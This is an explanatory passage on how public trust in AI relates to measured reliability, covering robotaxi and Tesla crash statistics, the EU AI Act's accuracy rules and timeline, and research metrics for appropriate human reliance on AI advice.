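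Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, since they come from people seeking compensation. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, the comparison found that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was with people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

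Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. The crash record covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo says none of its cities in the comparison gets appreciable snow.

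### How to read low trust in a safer car

On this evidence, most Americans are reluctant to ride in self-driving cars, even though Waymo, the largest operator, has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A low trust score would have been a poor guide to Waymo's safety, just as a high one was a poor guide to the accuracy of medical answers.

The 87 percent who withheld their trust were not necessarily wrong. AAA and Pew asked about self-driving cars in general, not about Waymo in Phoenix, and other companies may have worse records. People in Minneapolis have little evidence about how a robotaxi would handle winter there. People may also have reasons unrelated to crashes, and could accept all of Waymo's figures and still refuse to ride. KPBS (2026) describes a University of California San Diego study in which willingness to embrace driverless cars was linked to fears about job losses and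 income inequality.

The visibility of failures probably affects trust too. Chatbot users see many helpful answers and miss many of the errors, which encourages too much trust. A single robotaxi crash can make national news, while the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's comparison implies were avoided get no such coverage.

Among Pew's respondents, 40 percent of those who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Some of this difference must exist because people who are already comfortable are more likely to choose to ride. An uneventful ride is also very weak evidence of safety. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about one in 53,000 five-mile trips would end in an injury crash. In a car five times as dangerous, about one in 10,600 would, so almost every passenger would still have an uneventful ride and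 feel reassured.

### Drivers who trust their cars too much

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they drive themselves within a set area and under set conditions. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road constantly. Tesla's Autopilot and the more advanced system it sells as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" are both Level 2.

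In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Fifty-three percent of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users of all three were also more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unaided.

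These owners had far more experience of their cars than most of AAA's respondents had of robotaxis, yet many were comfortable with something the cars could not safely do. Their experience may even have made them more comfortable, because a driver whose system handles a motorway correctly for months gets no practice in noticing the rare moment when it fails.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of 956 reported crashes involving Teslas. It concluded that foreseeable misuse by the driver had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before the impact. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and attributed the gap to Tesla's weak checks of whether drivers were paying attention.

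Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall was adequate, because updated cars had also crashed. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman. The driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, testified, "I trusted the technology too much." That October, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving after reports of cars running red lights.

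None of this establishes that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. NHTSA had a count of crashes but not a reliable rate, partly because Tesla did not learn of every crash. For years, Tesla published its own rates, which were about one crash per 6 or 7 million miles with Autopilot, compared with one per 700,000 miles for the average US car. But it mostly counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure covered all crashes reported to police. NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of those. Measured in Tesla's way, the average car would have one crash per

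700,000 / 0.18 ≈ 3.9 million miles,

so most of Autopilot's apparent ninefold or tenfold advantage disappears. The rest may reflect the kind of road, since people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent. In 2024, IIHS reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes at all.

In surveys from 2019 to 2025, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that drivers increasingly preferred Level 2 driver assistance, trusted it more and thought it safer, but became less comfortable with robotaxis. Trust therefore rose for driver assistance, which has little evidence of a safety benefit, and fell for robotaxis, for which the evidence is strong. Familiarity may explain both trends, since many people now own a car with driver assistance.

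The names of driving systems could also affect how much people trust them. Automotive Fleet reports that 22 percent of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot to drive a car without supervision. In December 2025, a California administrative judge ruled that Tesla's use of the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had misled consumers, and the company later stopped using Autopilot in its marketing in California.

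In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more strongly that the technology cares about people's well-being, but were no more likely to intend to use it. The difference in beliefs may have come from the content of the guidelines rather than the label, because the "trustworthy" version mentioned caring about ethical norms.

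### How many miles are enough

Waymo's mileage measures use, but here it also supports a conclusion about reliability because Waymo records the failures too. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

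If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The fleet has to drive far enough that a car exactly as dangerous as the average would have had only a 5 percent chance of getting through without a death. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the distance they would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so distance is less of an obstacle now.

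Waymo has now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, but it doesn't pass this test, which requires that many miles without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. With one death, a fleet needs 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two it needs 578 million. It is debatable whether to count a death that the robotaxi did not cause, but human death rates include such cases too. Waymo says it has not driven enough to judge its effect on deaths.

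Measuring common failures takes much less driving. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would need about 800,000 miles without one to show a lower rate. This is why the evidence is strong on injuries but still thin on deaths. The formula also assumes that the fleet stays the same. Waymo pools results from many software versions, so a bad update could raise the crash rate for some time before the pooled results showed it.

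A company that announces ten million trips has disclosed at most the number of trials, *n*. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of failures, because a safe fleet and a dangerous one can both complete ten million trips. Miles are a better measure of exposure than trips, since some trips are much longer than others.

A list of crashes is equally incomplete without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, but it doesn't use mileage and acknowledges that it therefore can't show crash rates. Waymo has 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Yet these make up 48 percent of its injury crashes, compared with 17 percent of the number expected from human drivers, because other types of crash fell even more. The mix alone could therefore make it seem that Waymo has a special problem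 with rear-end crashes.

In a crash rate, the incidents and the miles must cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents with autonomous vehicles by miles driven and gets 1.67 per million miles, close to a human crash rate of about 2.1. But the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses, while the miles are only from California. The paper warns against relying on the comparison.

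### Why chatbots are harder to judge from use

A chatbot company knows how many answers its product gives, so it can count exposure, but it usually learns of an error only if a user notices it and complains. Suppose the company wants to show that no more than one answer in 1,000 is wrong. If experts check every answer, the same formula requires 3.0 / 0.001, or about 3,000 answers without an error. If the company relies on complaints and users report a share *d* of the errors, it needs

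3,000 / *d* answers without a complaint.

If users report one error in 100, the figure is 300,000 answers. If they report one in 10,000, it is 30 million. The company doesn't know which rate applies, so even a very large number of answers without complaints would be inconclusive. This is much less of a problem for a robotaxi operator counting injury crashes, because sensors, police and injured people all help reveal them.

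Chatbot errors are also less independent than crashes. A model that has learned the wrong dose for a common drug may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks about it, and a million conversations on other subjects would not reveal it.

Developers can have experts grade a random sample of real answers instead of relying on complaints. This is far quicker than driving 275 million miles, but the sample has to include enough questions where mistakes do harm. If 1 percent of questions are medical, a random sample of 3,000 answers will include about 30 medical ones. Even if all 30 were correct, developers could conclude only that the error rate for medical answers is probably below about 10 percent.

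## The EU AI Act: public trust as a route to wider use

Companies can measure how often their AI systems fail, but they may see little reason to pay for the tests if users are happy with the product. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require companies to test systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as programs that score loan applicants or help to diagnose disease. But its supporters also justified it as a way to make people trust AI more and so use it more.

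### From trust to uptake

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set out this reasoning four years earlier in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The white paper called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills. The Commission argued that clear rules would build trust among consumers and businesses "and therefore speed up the uptake of the technology".

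The aim remained in the final law. Under Article 1, one purpose of the Act is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Parliament and Council repeated this purpose in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

The argument has four steps:

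1. Regulation makes AI systems more trustworthy.
2. People notice the improvement.
3. They trust AI more.
4. They use AI more.

Only the first step is about the systems, and the White Paper doesn't keep it separate from the others. Its introduction calls trustworthiness a prerequisite for uptake, while a later passage attributes slow uptake to a lack of trust. Trustworthiness isn't strictly a prerequisite, because people often use bad products they believe are good. If uptake depends on that belief, a persuasive advertisement might increase uptake as much as a safety law.

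The Commission gave no figures for its claim about lack of trust, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the Melbourne and Stack Overflow surveys, in which AI use rose while trust fell. Trust could still affect particular uses. For instance, a hospital might hold back a diagnostic system because it expects patients to object.

The second step is doubtful too, since most people in the Melbourne survey did not know of any law that applied to AI. Even when people notice a reform, they may not react as lawmakers hope. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, give the example of a British rule that required annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments. It was meant to make research more transparent, but it seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Publishing the error rates of AI systems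 could have a similar effect. If people had overestimated the systems, lower trust would be an improvement, but by the White Paper's reasoning it would look like a failure.

The White Paper also describes a route to wider use that doesn't depend on public opinion. Common rules would give companies legal certainty and spare them a different law in each country. If AI use grows once the Act applies in full, the growth alone won't show whether trust contributed.

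### What the word "trustworthy" does

Dorsch and Deroy's experiment provides some evidence on the later steps. They gave people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three driving scenarios and answer eight questions about accepting the technology. The label made no significant difference to participants' overall acceptance, how competent they thought the technology was, or whether they intended to use it. It also did not change how far they held the AI accountable in the scenarios.

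Besides agreeing more that the technology cares about people's well-being, those who read about "trustworthy" AI thought it would be easier to learn to use. This second result is weak. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect, was 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers tested eight questions. If the label did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

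1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34, or 34 percent.

A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.006. The well-being result (p = 0.003) meets this stricter threshold, but the ease-of-learning result does not.

The best-supported effect of the "trustworthy" guidelines was therefore to make car software seem kinder, but not more competent or more attractive to use. Every participant read one of the two labels, so the experiment can't show whether either word raises trust compared with no label. It does suggest that a government would lose little uptake by calling a system reliable instead of trustworthy, as Dorsch and Deroy also conclude.

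### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues also criticise the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, arguing that it equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks. It let providers (the companies that develop systems or sell them under their own name) put a high-risk system on the market if it passed a "conformity assessment", a check that it met the legal requirements, and the remaining risk was acceptable. The final Act keeps this structure.

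Laux and colleagues object that the decision about what is acceptable falls mainly to the providers, who want to sell the system. Many providers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. In other cases, an outside testing organisation, called a notified body, does it for a fee. The researchers warn that notified bodies may be lenient to win repeat business, because providers can choose which one to hire.

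Judging whether a diagnostic system deserves trust requires some notion of acceptable risk, because no system is perfect and someone must decide how many errors are tolerable. NIST also leaves such thresholds to human judgement. The objection to who makes that decision is harder to answer. Laux and colleagues also complain that the proposal classified systems as either trustworthy or untrustworthy before they went on sale, although a system's quality can change later. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to manage risks throughout a system's life.

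Their other main concern is that citizens' trust may not match the quality of the systems. They searched for research on trust in governments' use of AI and found 541 papers, but only nine empirical studies met all their criteria. None of the nine had participants from the EU, so the Commission had little evidence about how EU citizens would respond.

One of the clearer findings was that people trust AI more when a human takes part in the decision. In an experiment in Japan, Aoki asked people about nursing-care plans made with and without AI. They tended to trust the AI-assisted plan more if they had read that a human was still involved. Laux and colleagues point out that telling people this could raise trust even if the human has almost no influence. A benefits office could employ someone to approve every recommendation unread, which might raise its trust score without changing its error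 rate.

Usage figures would be no better a guide to trust here, since citizens often can't choose how a public office handles their case. The White Paper called it essential that hospitals, public administrations and transport services "rapidly begin to deploy" AI. Such deployment would raise usage regardless of what the public thought of AI.

Laux and colleagues add that people may accept the risks of a technology because they trust the institutions that regulate it. In that case, people have to trust the Act before it can raise their trust in AI. This fits the Melbourne survey, in which confidence in institutions was the strongest predictor of trust.

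### Certified signals

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, defend the Act against the charge that it confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Nobody can examine every system they encounter, so people need signals that someone else has. These signals, which Ho and Caals call proxies of trustworthiness, include conformity assessments and the CE marking, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU requirements. Providers and regulators share the work of checking, and a patient or job applicant can rely on the result without understanding the system.

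On this reading, judgements about acceptable risk are a tool for making systems comply with the law and do not define trustworthiness. Ho and Caals say the Act tries to create an environment for trust rather than engineer trust itself.

If good systems get the mark and bad ones don't, trust in the mark is warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because that trust depends on the systems' quality. The mark's usefulness depends on how many bad systems also receive it. Suppose 70 out of 100 systems are good enough for their task and all 70 receive the mark.

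| Bad systems that also receive the mark | Marked systems | Share of marked systems that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 73 | 96% |
| 24 of 30 | 94 | 74% |

In the second case, choosing a marked system is hardly better than choosing one at random, which would yield a good one 70 percent of the time. But the mark looks the same in both cases, so someone has to test a sample of marked systems independently to find out how reliable the mark is.

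For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the CE marking will rest on the provider's own assessment. Providers who make false declarations risk a fine, so the mark would still carry some information, but less than a rigorous outside test would. Ho and Caals's defence therefore depends on the quality of the supervision behind the mark. They also accept that the usual signals are not enough for systems still under trial, such as those in a "regulatory sandbox", where a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision.

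In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel makes a different objection, that the phrase "trustworthy AI" shifts attention from companies to their products. Better testing would not remove this objection, because a model could pass every technical test while its maker used it to dominate a market or manipulate citizens. The Act does hold companies responsible for their software by imposing duties and fines on them. But a mark on a product still reveals little about how much power its maker has.

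### What Article 15 requires

The accuracy rules are the best evidence that the Act does not treat public trust as proof of quality. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity includes resisting attackers who try to corrupt the training data or design inputs that cause mistakes. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.

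*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act turns some ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. A provider can't meet these requirements with a survey in which 90 percent of users trust the product, and a system can comply even if nobody trusts it. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) criticises the Act for promoting trustworthy AI without an explicit policy goal for human trust, but that omission is an advantage when judging a system's quality.

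The weakness of Article 15 is that it requires "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number, and the choice of metric can make a poor system look good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan applicants would default. Program A approves everyone. Program B rejects 40 of the 50 who would default, but also 60 who would have repaid. Program A is 95% accurate and Program B is 93% accurate, even though A identifies none of the defaulters.

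| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters correctly rejected | 0 | 40 |
| Good applicants correctly approved | 950 | 890 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 93% |

Program A has the higher accuracy but is useless for finding defaulters. Whether Program B is better depends on how much a default costs the bank and how much a wrongful refusal harms an applicant, and overall accuracy treats the two errors as equal. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so the article's practical effect will depend largely on how well other people fill in these details.

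The declared accuracy also goes to the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, and a loan applicant may never see it. The White Paper's reasoning depends on the public noticing that systems have improved, and most people will have to learn this from the mark, news reports or their own experience.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 15 does not apply yet because the amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Most of those rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

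| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | In application since February 2025, with new bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
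| High-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I) | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |

The Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore examine a model directly instead of inferring its quality from its popularity. But the accuracy requirements of Article 15 still don't apply to an ordinary chatbot, because they cover only high-risk systems.

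The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were behind schedule. They also confirmed a generous exemption for high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules apply. These systems do not have to meet the rules unless their design changes significantly, and providers can go on selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

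A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2029 that has never had to meet the accuracy rules in Article 15 of the AI Act. The system might still carry a CE marking, because the EU's law on medical devices requires one. A patient who took the marking as proof that the system met those rules would be mistaken.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards that are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into specific procedures. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities will presume that a company following a listed standard complies with the requirements that standard covers.

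A Council of the EU presentation shows that the deadline for the standards slipped from April 2025 to August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional measure and says that comments from the consultation will then have to wait for the next version. A flaw spotted during the consultation could therefore remain in the first version that companies use.

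A standard on quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Quality management can help to prevent errors but doesn't show how many remain. Two other CEN-CENELEC standards, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, reached the consultation stage in May 2026. *prEN 18282* is listed for publication in January 2027.

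Surveys up to the end of 2026 can't show whether the accuracy rules raise public trust, because no provider has yet had to follow them. Some companies may have improved their systems in advance, and some people may feel reassured simply because the Act exists, but a trust score would not distinguish the effect of better systems from the effect of reassurance.

### Where public opinion could still enter

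Whether a system complies with the Act does not depend on public opinion, but whether the policy is judged a success might. Officials who want to show that the Act works will find it easier to count users than to measure errors, and the White Paper's reasoning gives them grounds to treat wider use as a success. Article 1, however, refers to the uptake of *trustworthy* AI. Overall adoption can rise while the uptake of AI that meets the Act's requirements falls. For example, the share of companies using AI for hiring could rise from 20 to 30 percent while the share using a system that meets the requirements falls from 15 to 12 percent.

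Ho and Caals accept that actions which increase uptake may still fall short of trustworthiness if they lack competence. An evaluation of the Act would therefore need error rates and records of harm from systems in use, as well as adoption figures.

The US government similarly paired trust with wider use in April 2025, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget sent federal agencies a memorandum called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It directs them to remove obstacles to using AI and presents its safeguards as a way to foster public trust. The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and give people a way to appeal.

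These checks apply to the system and the agency that runs it, so a high trust score cannot replace them. The same is true in the EU. Agencies must also seek feedback from users and the public, which can reveal problems that the tests missed. The memorandum covers only the government's own use of AI, whereas the Act also covers private companies.

NIST came closer to scoring trust itself. In the 2021 draft *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, Stanton and Jensen modelled a user's trust as the product of the person's general readiness to trust and their perception of the system. That perception depends on what the system is like to use and on whether its accuracy, security and other technical qualities seem sufficient for the task. The same accuracy might seem sufficient for recommending music but not for diagnosing a disease.

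The model reasonably explains why people trust a system and allows for differences between tasks. It would fail as a test of the system's trustworthiness for the same reason as the questionnaires, because a company could raise the score by making an inaccurate product more pleasant to use. NIST's 2023 list of what makes a system trustworthy avoids this problem.

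## Measures of appropriate reliance: scoring trust against correct answers

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance by checking users' decisions against the correct answers. This can stop a pleasant but inaccurate product from scoring well, but it takes more work than measuring trust because someone has to know which advice was right.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed the studies that do this. They searched two databases for work published since 2018, which gave 729 results, and kept 22 studies. The number is small partly because they accepted only full peer-reviewed papers that tested people. They also rejected several studies that recorded only how often people agreed with an AI or changed their answers because of it. Even the 22 remaining studies often include such counts alongside better ones:

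| Measure | What researchers count | Studies | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions | 16 | Yes |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice that people accept | 13 | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 10 | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers that people keep when the AI is wrong | 9 | Yes |
| Under-reliance | Right advice that people reject | 8 | Yes |
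| Agreement | Decisions that match the advice | 8 | No |
| Switching | Decisions that people change after seeing the advice | 8 | No |

Accuracy is the most common measure, but it doesn't show how people used the AI. A participant who knew every answer and ignored the advice would get the same score as one who knew nothing and followed perfect advice.

### One decision, three labels

In most of these experiments, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sequences. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying them, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. Five of the eight sequences are enough to show how the views differ:

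| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
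| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Ten studies take the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the final decision. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which also includes the person's first answer and leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The remaining two take the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person.

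The bottom row shows a weakness of the traditional view. Suppose a student thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a chatbot agrees. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, although the student would have been wrong without the chatbot.

The labels also make papers hard to compare. A person who gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows appropriate reliance in the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. A reader who combined over-reliance rates from both kinds of paper would be mixing good decisions with bad ones.

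### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the appropriateness view. Their measure consists of two ratios, each between 0 and 1:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm

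Researchers have to collect a person's answer before showing the AI's advice, because otherwise they can't tell whether the advice changed the person's mind. They leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, because a person who keeps that answer may be relying on the AI or on their own judgment.

Suppose Anna and Ben each disagree with an AI on 60 questions. The AI is right on 40 of them and wrong on 20.

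| | Cases | Anna follows the AI | Ben follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| All disagreements | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Relative AI reliance | | 30/40 = 0.75 | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | | 5/20 = 0.25 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

Both follow the AI in 75 percent of disagreements, so an acceptance rate would not distinguish them. The ratios do, because Anna resisted only 5 of the 20 wrong answers and Ben resisted 15. Schemmer and colleagues would call Anna's pattern over-reliance.

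Anna's ratios add up to 1, which means she followed right and wrong advice at the same rate. The ratios also add up to 1 for someone who accepts all advice (1 and 0) or rejects all of it (0 and 1), so a high value for one ratio means little without the other.

An intervention can therefore seem helpful if researchers look only at relative AI reliance or only at relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3 and 32.9 percent, compared with explanations based only on features of the case. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent lower with examples than without any explanation. The ranges are wide, but we would expect this pattern if examples mainly made people more willing to accept advice, whether good or bad.

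Combining cases of right and wrong advice in one score causes a similar problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

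A combined score can rise without any improvement in judgement because most AI advice is right. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time, and explanations lead people to accept 5 percentage points more of its right advice and 5 points more of its wrong advice. The share of advice that people handle correctly then changes by

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = +3 points.

Each participant must also make many decisions for their ratios to be reliable. Schemmer and colleagues gave each of their 200 participants 16 hotel reviews and asked which were fake. The AI was wrong about 8 of them. A participant who was initially right about half of those 8 would have only four chances to keep a correct answer despite wrong advice, so a single decision would change their relative self-reliance by 0.25. Averages across a large group are much more reliable than one person's score.

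### How much people rely and how well they choose

Suppose Anna and the AI also agreed on another 40 questions, with both right on 30 and both wrong on 10, and that she kept those answers. On all 100 questions, Anna would have scored 50 alone and the AI 70. With its advice, she scored

30 + 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 65.

Anna's results support conflicting conclusions about whether she should have relied on the AI more or less. She did worse than the AI, so she would have done better by following it every time. Yet she accepted 15 wrong answers and rejected only 10 right ones, which suggests she relied on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces this contradiction because it mixes how often a person follows the AI with whether the person picks the right occasions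 to follow it.

Their framework separates the two by comparing a person's score with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. If each right answer is worth one point, Anna's case works out as follows:

| Quantity | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the AI and never following it | 70 |
| Benchmark | The best possible choice in every disagreement | 90 |
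| Benchmark at Anna's level of reliance | The best possible choices while following the AI in 45 of 60 disagreements | 85 |
| Anna's performance | What she scored | 65 |

The benchmark is 90 rather than 100 because choosing between two wrong answers cannot help. The gap between baseline and benchmark, 20 points, is the most that Anna and the AI could gain by combining their judgement. Guo and colleagues use this gap as the unit for both losses:

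- reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely: (90 − 85) / 20 = 0.25
- discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong occasions: (85 − 65) / 20 = 1.00

Anna loses four times as much from poor discrimination as from the wrong level of reliance. A warning that AI makes mistakes could lower her score to 60 if it led her to follow the AI in a random half of the disagreements. She needs help recognising which answers are wrong, as did the people in the confidence experiment who could not tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones.

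The calculation assumes that an ideal decision-maker could tell who was right in every disagreement, which is often unrealistic. If nothing in the questions, the advice or her own knowledge indicated when the AI was wrong, Anna could do no better than follow it every time and score 70. By that standard she relied on it too *little*. The appropriate level of reliance therefore depends on what a person could have known at the time. If a doctor ignores a highly reliable test on a whim and happens to be right, a measure based only on correct answers would count her decision as appropriate, even though it was a bad one.

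Measuring losses in points also lets researchers count some mistakes as worse than others. When a person and an AI are equally likely to be right, it hardly matters whose judgment the person follows. If one kind of error is more serious, such as missing a cancer, researchers can give it a larger penalty.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one by Bansal and co-authors, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's advice did not improve their results, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their results only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

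The reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews found that the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from human judgement. Such an experiment cannot show much about how well people and AI work together. One practical result, though, was that people shown the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people shown its answer with the influential words highlighted.

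In the last experiment, by Fogliato and co-authors, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice came closer to the ideal level of reliance than those who saw the advice immediately, although their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Asking for a first answer therefore seems to change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review ask for one. Many people ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own, so their reliance may be less appropriate than the laboratory figures suggest.

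To calculate the benchmark, researchers also have to estimate what an ideal person could have learned from each case. Guo and colleagues' main method treats every case as fully predictable, which makes the ideal score too high, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate. Their framework also covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't cover someone who edits a chatbot's draft and keeps half of it.

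### Self-ratings are no substitute

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) does not support replacing a test of AI literacy with people's own ratings of how well they understand and judge AI, though ratings would be much cheaper to collect. It combined three studies that had compared self-ratings with test scores, and the correlation was 0.055, with a 95 percent interval from −0.047 to 0.156. Self-ratings would therefore account for about 0.3 percent of the variation in test scores. All three studies come from one research programme, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

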